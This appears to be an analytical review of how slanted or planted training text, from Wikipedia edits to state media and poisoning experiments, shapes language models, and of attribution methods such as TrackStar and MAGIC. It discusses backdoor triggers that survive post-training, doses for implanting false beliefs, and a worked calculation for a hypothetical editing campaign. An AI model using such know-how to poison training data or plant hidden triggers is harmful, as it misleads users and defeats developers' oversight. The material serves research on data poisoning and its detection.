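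*Formality is Favored* (2024) found that when training texts contradict each other, models tend to learn the version from formal sources such as newspapers and scientific reports. It suggests this is because formal texts usually agree with the rest of the data. A Wikipedia paragraph might therefore have more influence than an equally long blog comment, especially if it repeats what newspapers have said. The same preference would also increase the influence of reliable sources that describe the subject differently.

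Planted text may also have less competition than the total amount of text on a subject suggests. Few people publish articles arguing that Airbus is better than Boeing for rural pilots or cargo companies, so little text directly contradicted what Graf and colleagues planted. That may be why the number of tokens predicted the effect fairly well. An unusual emphasis on Wikipedia could also meet little contradiction, for example if an article stresses hen welfare at a company that other writers discuss only as an employer. But those writers still give the model many examples of describing the company without mentioning hen welfare.

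### What survives post-training

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of the planted preference after post-training. When planted text in chat format made up 0.1 percent of the training data, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift and the largest kept 14 percent. If that trend continued, far larger commercial models would keep almost none of the shift.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a newer paper by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), found the opposite trend. Hu and colleagues planted text to teach models to take a harmful action only when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of which were planted. After supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, the smallest model took the action for 13.1 percent of the test prompts, the middle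 one for 51.9 percent and the largest for 92.7 percent. A prompt counted if the model took the action at least once in 32 attempts, so these figures exaggerate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is again competition from clean data. Post-training changes how the model gives ordinary answers, which is where a bias towards Boeing appears, but clean post-training data contains nothing about a secret trigger, so it doesn't train the model to unlearn one. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. That might also help a framing persist, but there is no sign of it in Graf and colleagues' results.

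The two experiments also gave different results for prose. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, unlabelled text had no effect after post-training, while the other formats still had a small one. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, prose describing the planted behaviour produced it on 92.7 percent of prompts, while sample conversations demonstrating it did so on only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues think the model learned the prose as knowledge and the conversations as a habit that later training could overwrite.

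Variety could also explain the difference, since Hu and colleagues' prose covered thousands of topics in 50 styles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts. If variety makes planted text last, Wikipedia edits have an advantage, because a group that adds the same emphasis to a hundred articles has to write a different paragraph for each.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the dose in their largest model, using a trigger that was harder to activate. The attack succeeded on 20.0 percent of prompts at a dose of 0.1 percent, 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent. The slight rise at the lowest dose is probably noise, because the researchers trained only one model at each dose. That dose amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Teaching a model a complicated behaviour that survives post-training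 apparently takes far more text than teaching it a simple one that is measured before post-training.

Two other studies had opposite results on whether a learned effect survives later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, in models with up to 8 billion weights, and found that preference optimization on clean data deactivated it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pretraining corpus changed how a model later behaved, and that the effect lasted through post-training and further fine-tuning on unrelated material. This effect needs no trigger, so it is a more relevant precedent for framing than a backdoor is. It also shows that the steep decline Graf and colleagues found does not always occur.

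Post-training data may matter more than the size of the model. Some of the training that makes assistants safe, polite and helpful probably discourages them from calling one brand better than another, but it gives them far less guidance on whether to mention a fine for polluting a river in the first or the fourth sentence about a food company. A planted emphasis might therefore survive post-training even if a planted opinion would not, but none of these experiments measured emphasis.

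### The dose of a small campaign

Suppose a group adds a section of 150 tokens, about 110 words, to each of 120 Wikipedia articles about food companies. If the corpus contains three copies of each section and the developer uses each copy three times, the model trains on every section nine times. This is a high estimate, since the final mix of Dolma 3 used the average Wikipedia document less than once.

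120 sections × 150 tokens × 9 readings = 162,000 tokens

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, this is a dose of about 1 part in 93 million. That is about 900 times smaller than 0.001 percent, the lowest dose at which Graf and colleagues tested a preference, and about 150 times smaller than the lowest dose in Souly and colleagues' successful attacks. If the model read each section only once, the dose would be about 1 part in 830 million.

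The two hypotheses give very different predictions for this campaign. If the effect depends on the planted text's share of the corpus and shrinks in proportion to it, the 11.2-point shift that Graf and colleagues measured in their largest model would fall to about 0.01 points. The effect might shrink more slowly. In their smallest model, the last tenfold cut in the dose reduced the shift by a factor of about three, and the same pattern here would leave about 0.4 points. Either shift would be too small to measure with 60 test questions.

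If the number of tokens matters, the campaign has roughly as many as a successful experiment. At the lowest dose, Graf and colleagues' models with 260 and 709 million weights were trained on about 104,000 and 284,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by 6.5 and 11.1 points before post-training, and by 4.2 and 1.5 points afterwards. But all of those tokens promoted one company over one competitor, whereas the campaign spreads its tokens over 120 companies and makes no such comparisons.

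For a single article, the planted share of the text on its subject is probably the better measure. Pellworth Foods, the fictional company used earlier, has 20 pages in the corpus, each with 500 tokens about the company. If training repeats the Wikipedia article nine times and uses the other pages once, the planted section accounts for 1,350 of the 14,000 training tokens about Pellworth. If a famous company had a million such pages, the same section would account for 1,350 of about 500 million tokens.

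| Compared with | Tokens in total | Planted tokens | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 15 trillion | 162,000 | 0.0000011% |
| Text about a famous company | 500 million | 1,350 | 0.00027% |
| Text about Pellworth | 14,000 | 1,350 | 9.6% |

The planted share is about 35,000 times higher for Pellworth than for the famous company. The page counts are invented, but any realistic figures would produce a huge gap. If the model were trained on every page about Pellworth only once, the planted share would be 1.5 percent, still far more than a few editors could achieve for a famous company.

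The same conversion works for Graf and colleagues' doses. If one token in 10,000 of their ordinary training text concerned Boeing or Airbus, a dose of 0.001 percent would make up about 9 percent of all the training text about the two companies, and a dose of 0.1 percent would make up 91 percent. By this measure, the section on Pellworth is comparable to the lowest dose they tested, even though it is a tiny part of the corpus. Its share is also close to the 10 percent of false statements that had little effect in Churina and colleagues' experiment.

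A high share of planted text is not enough if the model hardly learns about the subject. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's ability to answer a factual question depends on how many training documents discuss the people or things in the question. A model trained on only 20 pages about Pellworth may retain almost nothing about the company, including what the planted section says. Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, common facts changed more than specialised ones, although their models were trained on each fact far more often than any model would be trained on facts about Pellworth.

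A few contributors are therefore most likely to influence what a model says about subjects between these extremes, which have enough text for the model to learn something but not so much that one article makes little difference. With 1,000 pages on a company, the planted section would be about 0.3 percent of the text. Someone who controlled the framing of the whole Wikipedia article could influence several times as much text.

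The campaign could also affect how a model describes food companies in general. The model might forget the section about Pellworth but learn from 120 similar sections that descriptions of food companies usually mention how they treat hens. All 162,000 tokens would reinforce this pattern, and they would make up a substantial share of the text about these obscure companies. But the model would also train on text about thousands of other food companies whose articles the group never edited, and that text would reinforce the opposite pattern.

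## Whether models take on slant from ordinary text

Training on thousands of slanted but ordinary-looking articles can change how a model answers political questions. These articles contain no triggers and don't all repeat a verdict such as "Citroen is better than Renault", so they resemble slanted Wikipedia prose more than most planted text does. However, they number far more than a few contributors could write, and many make disputed claims as well as selecting facts.

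### Measuring framing in a model

A model may leave out a fact because its training texts played it down, or because it never learned the fact. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model overemphasizes the river fine paid by Pellworth Foods, the fictional maker of ready meals. The researcher could use two prompts that differ only in the company's name, one naming Pellworth Foods and the other naming Marlbrook Kitchens, a similar fictional company that paid a similar fine.

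> Write a three-sentence introduction to Pellworth Foods for a business directory.

> Write a three-sentence introduction to Marlbrook Kitchens for a business directory.

The model mentions the fine in 45 of 100 introductions to Pellworth, but in only 12 of 100 to Marlbrook. This looks like a slant against Pellworth. But when the researcher asks directly whether each company has ever paid a fine for pollution, the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time for Pellworth and 25 percent of the time for Marlbrook. If the model can mention only what it knows, then

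rate of mention = chance that it knows the fact × chance that it mentions the fact if it knows it

The last term is 50 percent for Pellworth (45/90) and 48 percent for Marlbrook (12/25), so almost all of the gap comes from knowledge. If Wikipedia edits caused the gap, the model learned a fact from them rather than an emphasis, although people reading the introductions couldn't tell the difference.

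Other measures have the same weakness:

| Measure | How it works | How knowledge can look like framing |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Compare answers to prompts that differ in one detail | The model may know more about one of the subjects |
| Stance scores | Rate open answers on a scale from hostile to favourable | A model that knows only about the fine will sound hostile |
| Unprompted mentions | Count which facts the model brings up, and in what order | It can't bring up Pellworth's treatment plant if it never learned about it |
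| Comparison across languages | Ask the same question in two languages and compare the translated answers | The training texts in each language may report different facts |
| Perplexity | Check whether the model predicts a friendly or a critical text better | It may do better on names and figures it already knows, whatever the slant |

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) uses perplexity to study the political leanings of base models. Perplexity is useful here because base models have had no post-training and often don't follow instructions.

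The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on law, medicine, finance and robotics, using questions that presented the same facts in different ways. Models that did well on each version of a question could still give inconsistent answers across versions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) scores political answers on a five-point scale and counts a reversal when changing a single contested term moves the answer to the opposite side of neutral. Both tests measure slant that comes from the user's question, so a researcher looking for slant from training has to keep the wording constant or average over many versions.

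Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, chose to average. They took 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries, such as one calling for free childcare three days a week. They put each statement to the model in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers each time, for 2,160 answers per statement. The score for a policy is

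stance = average of (a × r)

where a is 1 if the statement supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it, and r is the model's answer, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. A score near zero can mean that the model is balanced, but also that its answers are inconsistent.

Models also add their own framing. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with their source interviews and product reviews. Most of the models tested, which are now old, changed the framing in about 15 percent of cases, and one did so in 34.5 percent. A slanted answer is therefore weak evidence of slanted training text unless it can be compared with the answer of a similar model trained without that text.

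### News from a government script

The most thorough study of slanted prose in training data concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles.

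About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text reached the corpus through other websites.

To test the effect, the researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text. If the text made no difference, each copy's answer should have been the one more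 favourable to the Chinese government about half the time.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections had a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers also asked versions trained on 64,000 documents whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country, while the one trained on web pages answered yes.

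The comparison with unscripted articles is the most relevant to framing. Both sets came from state-controlled media and covered similar events, so the difference probably comes from how the scripts presented those events, which could include false or disputed claims as well as emphasis. The conditions favoured a large effect, because the model had seen little other Chinese text and trained on these articles last. Waight and colleagues describe the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

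The researchers looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce.

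The researchers repeated the comparison for 37 countries whose main language is little spoken elsewhere. Answers in the local language tended to favour the government more in countries with less press freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. These comparisons can't separate the effects of slanted presentation from those of missing information. Where critics can't publish, a model has less criticism to learn from, even if every article it trains on is accurate.

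Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and used mainly in one country. A small group that takes over a Wikipedia edition in such a language, as happened in Croatia, could meet the language condition but would find it harder to produce enough text. Pages from the Chinese Wikipedia, for example, make up 0.04 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, about a fortieth of the share that matched state-coordinated media.

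### Political text and rival encyclopedias

Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. There were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In tests, the labeling missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the real gap may be larger.

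The corpora's stances on eight policy issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the models trained on them. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish cause. The four pretraining corpora were even more similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's stances would probably also correlate strongly with a corpus it was not trained on. This makes it hard to link each model to its own data.

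Experiments that change the training text provide better evidence of cause. According to Ceron and colleagues, earlier attempts to steer models towards particular political opinions, including one in a 2023 paper by Feng and others, changed the models' leaning slightly. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes a newer experiment that is closer to the case of Wikipedia. The experiment gave the same model, Qwen3-8B, further training on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI.

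The researchers then had the models debate users with different political views and measured how often a model adopted the user's position. The original model and the one trained on Wikipedia were more receptive to users on the left. Training on Grokipedia reversed this, making the model relatively more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right.

Encyclopedic prose can change a model's political behaviour. But the two encyclopedias differ in facts and sources as well as emphasis, and across a whole collection of articles. A few Wikipedia contributors could not produce a comparable change. Adopting a user's opinion is also a different behaviour from describing a subject in a slanted way.

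### Beliefs planted with synthetic documents

Some researchers create the training text themselves, so they know what it contains and how much there is. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made models believe false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. They typically trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents, or 20 million tokens, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

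They then tested how firmly the model held the false belief by asking it to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, criticise a text containing the false claim, and defend its view against another model. Beliefs that were at least somewhat plausible usually survived these tests, but absurd ones, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile.

The belief typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which is 1 to 5 million tokens about a single fact. The researchers also tried 500 documents. Many of the documents could be repeats, provided the fact was plausible. More varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but they helped it apply the belief in related situations.

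Slocum and colleagues found that attributing a claim to respected institutions instead of unknown ones had little effect on a model's belief in it, which is a reason to doubt that Wikipedia's reputation gives a paragraph extra influence. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the belief somewhat. They also found that clear, direct repetition of the claim mattered more than how realistic the documents were. A slanted article may never state the impression it creates, so a model may learn less from it.

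The experiment also accidentally changed what the model emphasized. Unless the researchers took precautions, such as mixing in ordinary web pages, the model brought up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Concentrated training on one subject can therefore make a model mention it more often. Ordinary pretraining is much less likely to do this, because any one subject is a tiny part of the text.

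*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared training a model on 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts with supplying the facts in the prompt. Beliefs from the prompt were easier to argue away, even after special training to make the model accept them. If the same is true of framing, a slant from training could be harder to argue away than one from an article the chatbot has just looked up. But Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts, and point out that opinions and larger systems of belief may behave differently.

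Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation that was also prose with no trigger, and it was much less concentrated. But it also consisted of false claims rather than a slanted selection of true ones.

### How much post-training decides

Several studies attribute a model's political leaning mainly to post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of three model families and concluded that post-training introduces the partisan pattern or greatly amplifies it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) studied three families of open models and found the base models close to neutral and the post-trained versions further left.

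Ceron and colleagues disagree in part. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as later versions, though less strongly. But the post-training data of example answers had about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a much larger imbalance than in pretraining. These findings are compatible if pretraining sets the direction and post-training makes it stronger or more consistent. Base models often give inconsistent answers, so a weak leaning can look like neutrality.

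Post-training can also make a leaning harder to see. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 percent in the base version of Gemma to 22.1 percent in the post-trained version, and also rose for Llama and Qwen. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that partisan associations remain inside the model after post-training. When the researchers pushed the internal activity of a base model and its post-trained version in the same partisan direction, the base model's text on politically charged prompts became partisan, but the post-trained model's stayed balanced.

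The paper treats an identical shift in both models' internal scores as evidence that the partisan structure survived. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the score depends only on the direction of the push and would be the same whatever the models wrote. The experiment does show that post-training can stop a partisan push from appearing in the models' text.

All of these studies concern politics, where developers have an obvious reason to train for neutrality. They have less reason to do so for food companies, so post-training might change a description of Pellworth much less. However, Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of a planted preference between brands.

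### The dispute over propaganda sites

Russia's Pravda network is the best-known apparent attempt to slant models by publishing text in bulk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites estimates that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to reach human readers. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training corpus. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own.

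In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Critics say this finding exaggerates the problem. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and did not properly distinguish answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

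In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues repeatedly put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, but only four of these used the site to support a false claim. Almost all the citations were in answers to very specific prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because they had found little else on the subject, which is known as a data void.

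Their explanation fits the citations well, but the test can't show whether the articles had changed the models' weights. The chatbots could search the web, so a false claim might have come from a page they had just found. Search could also have hidden an effect of training by finding articles that debunked the claim. Some of the models may have been trained before much of the network's material existed. NewsGuard's test doesn't answer the question either, because repeating a claim is not evidence that the model learned it in training.

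Deliberate seeding and data voids can also occur together. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure to false stories and deliberate attempts to influence chatbots. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. An obscure Wikipedia subject offers a similar opportunity, since a chatbot that searches for Pellworth may find little besides its Wikipedia article.

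### From thousands of documents to a few edits

The table compares how much text each study used with what changed.

| Study | Slanted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | 6,400 scripted articles, added after the original pretraining | More favourable answers about China in almost 80 percent of comparisons |
| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens) on one false fact, added after post-training | The belief typically began to appear |
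| Alber and colleagues | 2,000 false medical articles (1 million tokens), mixed into 100 billion tokens | Harmful answers increased by 4.8 percent |
| Ceron and colleagues | Whole corpora, with about 5 percent of documents leaning left or right | An average correlation of 0.88 with the models' stances, but no test of cause |

The imaginary group that adds a section to each of 120 food companies' articles would write 18,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the smallest known token count in the table. Slocum and colleagues needed at least a million tokens about a single fact, more than 6,000 times the 150 that the group would write about a single company such as Pellworth. If a model trained on the Pellworth section nine times, the million tokens would still be about 740 times as many.

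Teaching a model a framing might take less text than teaching it a false belief, because a true statement doesn't have to override what the model has already learned. It might also take more, because other texts describe the same company with a different emphasis. None of the experiments in the table held the facts constant and changed only which ones the text mentioned or put first. They show that large, consistent bodies of prose can slant a model's answers, but not how much text a framing needs at minimum or whether a handful of paragraphs is enough.

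## Tracing a model's behaviour back to particular edits

A model that brings up caged hens whenever someone asks about a food company may have learned this from Wikipedia, from the newspapers that Wikipedia's editors cited, or from campaigners' websites. To find out how much the Wikipedia edits contributed, a researcher needs to know how the model would have behaved without them. Data attribution methods try to estimate this without retraining the model with each text left out in turn.

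### The counterfactual question

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, attach a multiplier to each training text. A multiplier of 1 means that the text counts normally during training, and 0 means that it is absent. They write f for any number that someone can measure on the finished model, such as the probability that it mentions the river fine when introducing the fictional Pellworth Foods. An attribution method then has to estimate

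change without text i = f(multiplier of i is 0) − f(all multipliers are 1)

The obvious way to measure a text's effect on a model is to train the model again without it, but random differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single text. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models because the starting weights and the order of the texts vary. For a test in *LoRIF* (2026), researchers removed 50 passages one at a time from a training set of only 1,024 and repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a run). This took 2,550 training runs of a small model, and nobody could afford to pretrain a large model that many times.

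### The influence function

An influence function estimates the change from a single trained model. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the standard formula:

change without text i ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(i, θ)

- N is the number of training texts, and θ stands for all the weights of the trained model.
- ℓ(i, θ) is the loss on text i, and ∇ℓ(i, θ) is its gradient, a list with one entry for each weight.
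- H, the Hessian, is a square table that records how the average training gradient changes when each weight moves. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of f. The ᵀ is an instruction to multiply this list, entry by entry, with the list that results from the terms to its right, and to add up the products.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Removing text i removes its gradient from training. The inverse Hessian converts the missing gradient into a shift in the model's weights, and ∇f(θ) converts that shift into a change in behaviour.

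Suppose a toy model has one weight, θ, which estimates how often texts about Pellworth mention the fine. It trains on ten texts, four of which mention the fine. The loss on each text is ½(θ − x)², where x is 1 if the text mentions the fine and 0 if it doesn't, so training settles on θ = 0.4. For one of the four texts, the gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The Hessian is 1, and because f is θ itself, its gradient is also 1. The formula therefore predicts that θ would fall by 0.6/10 = 0.06 without that text. Retraining on the other nine texts gives θ = 3/9, a fall of 0.067, which is close to the estimate.

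Influence functions are much harder to apply to a language model. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a well-behaved loss, which is not true of large models. Ilyas and Engstrom note that influence functions work very well for simple statistical models, but that the usual approximations for large networks correlate only moderately with the results of retraining.

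### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed a method called TrackStar that can search an entire pretraining corpus. It compares the gradient of a training text with the gradient of a query, which is a prompt and its answer. If both gradients would move the model's weights in a similar direction, training on the text should make the answer more likely. The score is

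score = G(text) · G(query)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and

G = R^(−1/2) × P × (gradient of the loss ÷ √V), rescaled to length 1

V is the typical squared size of each entry in the gradient, and dividing by its square root stops a few large entries from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses the gradient's billions of entries to 65,536. R plays a similar role to the Hessian and gives less weight to directions that many texts share, such as those that reflect only the format of a question. Rescaling stops long passages with large gradients from getting high scores on every query.

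Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, about 160 billion tokens. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. Producing them takes a lot of computation, but researchers need to do it only once and can reuse them for any number of queries.

To validate TrackStar, researchers used about 5,400 facts, such as which country a college is in. They gave the finished model one extra training step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The average rise was 2.11 percent for TrackStar's ten best passages and 0.83 percent for a keyword search's ten best. However, the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Its top ten included such a passage for 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar.

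Many of the other passages TrackStar retrieved supported a guess at the answer. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Some passages were irrelevant, such as a page about a gaming podcast for a query about the car maker Cadillac.

A high similarity score is not evidence that a text caused an answer. The calculation uses only the two texts and the finished model, so it would also produce a score for a paragraph written after training ended. A text that taught the model a fact early in training may score low, because the model now predicts that fact well and learns little more from it. The validation test measured the effect of an extra training step at the end, which does not establish how the model would have answered if the text had been missing from the beginning.

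### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation that starts with the texts' multipliers and ends with f. The program saves the model's state during training, then goes through the steps in reverse order. At each step it calculates how a small change in the multipliers would have altered f through that step, and it adds up the results. This gives a score for every text, and the prediction for removing a set of texts S is

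change without S ≈ −(sum of the scores of all texts in S)

One backward pass through the training run can therefore predict the effect of removing any set of texts, but only on one f. Each pass takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. A pass took 15 minutes on one processor for a small image classifier, but it would be impractical for a pretraining run that occupies a data centre for weeks.

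Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by repeatedly deleting a random 1 percent of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.97 when fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion weights, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got somewhat worse with larger deletions of up to 20 percent, because MAGIC uses a linear approximation around the original training set and the true effect is not linear.

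In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small, old language model, 400 times on different subsets of Wikipedia text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.18 for TrackStar. TrackStar scored low partly because it compresses the gradients so heavily.

MAGIC is accurate, but it works only if small changes in the data lead to proportionately small changes in the trained model. Many standard training recipes need adjusting to meet this condition. MAGIC also requires the intermediate states of the training run. Companies that release models such as Llama publish only the final weights. As Quirke and colleagues point out, outsiders can therefore use MAGIC on those models only for fine-tuning they carry out themselves.

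Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computing resources needed to study many queries. Their methods rely on the fact that one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries, so finding only the average effect on, say, 80 queries about animal welfare takes one pass. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on a 92-million-weight language model trained on short stories.

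### Why a campaign is more than the sum of its edits

In the toy model, the formula estimates that removing any one of the four texts that mention the fine would change θ by −0.06, which adds up to −0.24 for all four. But removing all four together would lower θ from 0.4 to zero, a change of −0.4. The sum underestimates the change because each estimate assumes that the other three texts remain in the training data.

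Similar texts in a real corpus create the same problem. If two articles report Pellworth's broken promise, removing either one may hardly matter, although removing both would. Someone who scored a campaign's edits one at a time could therefore conclude that each is negligible even if they have a substantial effect together. Adding up the individual scores can also overstate the combined effect, because the second of two near-identical paragraphs contributes less than its own score suggests.

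Heo and colleagues correct for some of this by adding a term for every pair of texts in the group, which is large when the two texts affect f in similar ways. In tests on small classifiers, the corrected estimates matched the results of actual retraining substantially better than simple sums did. The correction accounts for curvature in f but not for errors in the predicted weight shift, which cause the whole discrepancy in the toy model.

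In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that summing the estimated effects of individual training examples correlated surprisingly well with the real effect of the group, even when the estimated size was badly wrong. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. Ilyas and Engstrom deleted examples at random, whereas a campaign's edits share a subject and often a message, so a good result on random deletions is limited evidence that a method would work on a campaign's edits.

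*GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines a group's influence as the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the group's data. It approximates the second model by making the first unlearn that data. However, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining, because suppressed behaviour can return and knowledge of related subjects can suffer.

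### The animal welfare study

Brazilek and colleagues used TrackStar and MAGIC to study the 125 edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 pages. They wrote 80 queries about animal welfare, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs", and 90 general queries about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

The TrackStar experiment used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It paired each of 36 animal welfare sections from the edited pages with a section on another subject from the same page, such as the company's history or finances. TrackStar then ranked all 72 sections for each query. If a section's subject made no difference, animal welfare sections would take half of the top places.

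| Places counted | Share held by animal welfare sections, for animal welfare queries | Share for general queries |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The MAGIC experiment used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, fine-tuned on 236 documents. Half were text from the edits, which came to 118 documents after seven empty records were excluded, and half were random passages from other Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuning was repeated with five different training orders. Each time, all ten of the most influential documents for the animal welfare queries came from the edits, compared with between four and six for the general queries. If the ranking were random, the chance of all ten coming from the edits in a single run would be less than 0.1 percent.

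The edits that most consistently ranked highest contained concrete, dated details. One edit, which was in the top ten in four of the five runs, described a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's criticism that progress was slow. Scorecard ratings and politicians' brief position statements did not consistently rank near the top.

Finally, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on the 118 edits and another on the 118 control passages, and measured perplexity on both sets of text.

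| Model | Perplexity on the edits | Perplexity on the control passages |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the control passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The researchers conclude that a small group of volunteers can shape how AI systems discuss animal welfare by editing Wikipedia. They disclose their ties to animal welfare organisations. They did the research at CaML, which generates synthetic pretraining text to make future AI systems consider animal welfare and therefore has an interest in showing that such text works. They offer the data and the fine-tuned models on request, so others can check the results.

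### Edits or subject matter

The TrackStar experiment shows that a section about animal welfare is more similar to a query about animal welfare than a section about finances is. Nearly a third of the top five places still went to sections on other subjects. A keyword search might have separated the two kinds of section more sharply, since many of the queries contain the words "animal welfare". As the researchers argue, the general queries help rule out the explanation that the volunteers' sections were longer or better written, but they can't distinguish these edits from other text on the same subject.

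The MAGIC experiment has the same difficulty, and its controls were even less similar to the edits. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately chose unrelated passages, explaining that earlier versions of the same articles would have shared names and topics with the edits and weakened the contrast. But a model would have trained on those earlier versions if the volunteers had never edited the pages, so leaving them out made the contrast larger but less informative about the campaign.

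It is also unclear how much the queries reveal about the model's answers. MAGIC measured the model's loss on each query, and the researchers' examples are questions or search phrases without answers. If the queries contained nothing else, the loss measured how well the model predicted the words of the query. Training on 118 passages about animal welfare would make a phrase such as "Restaurant F animal welfare" more predictable whatever the passages said, so statements from companies praising their own treatment of hens might have produced the same result.

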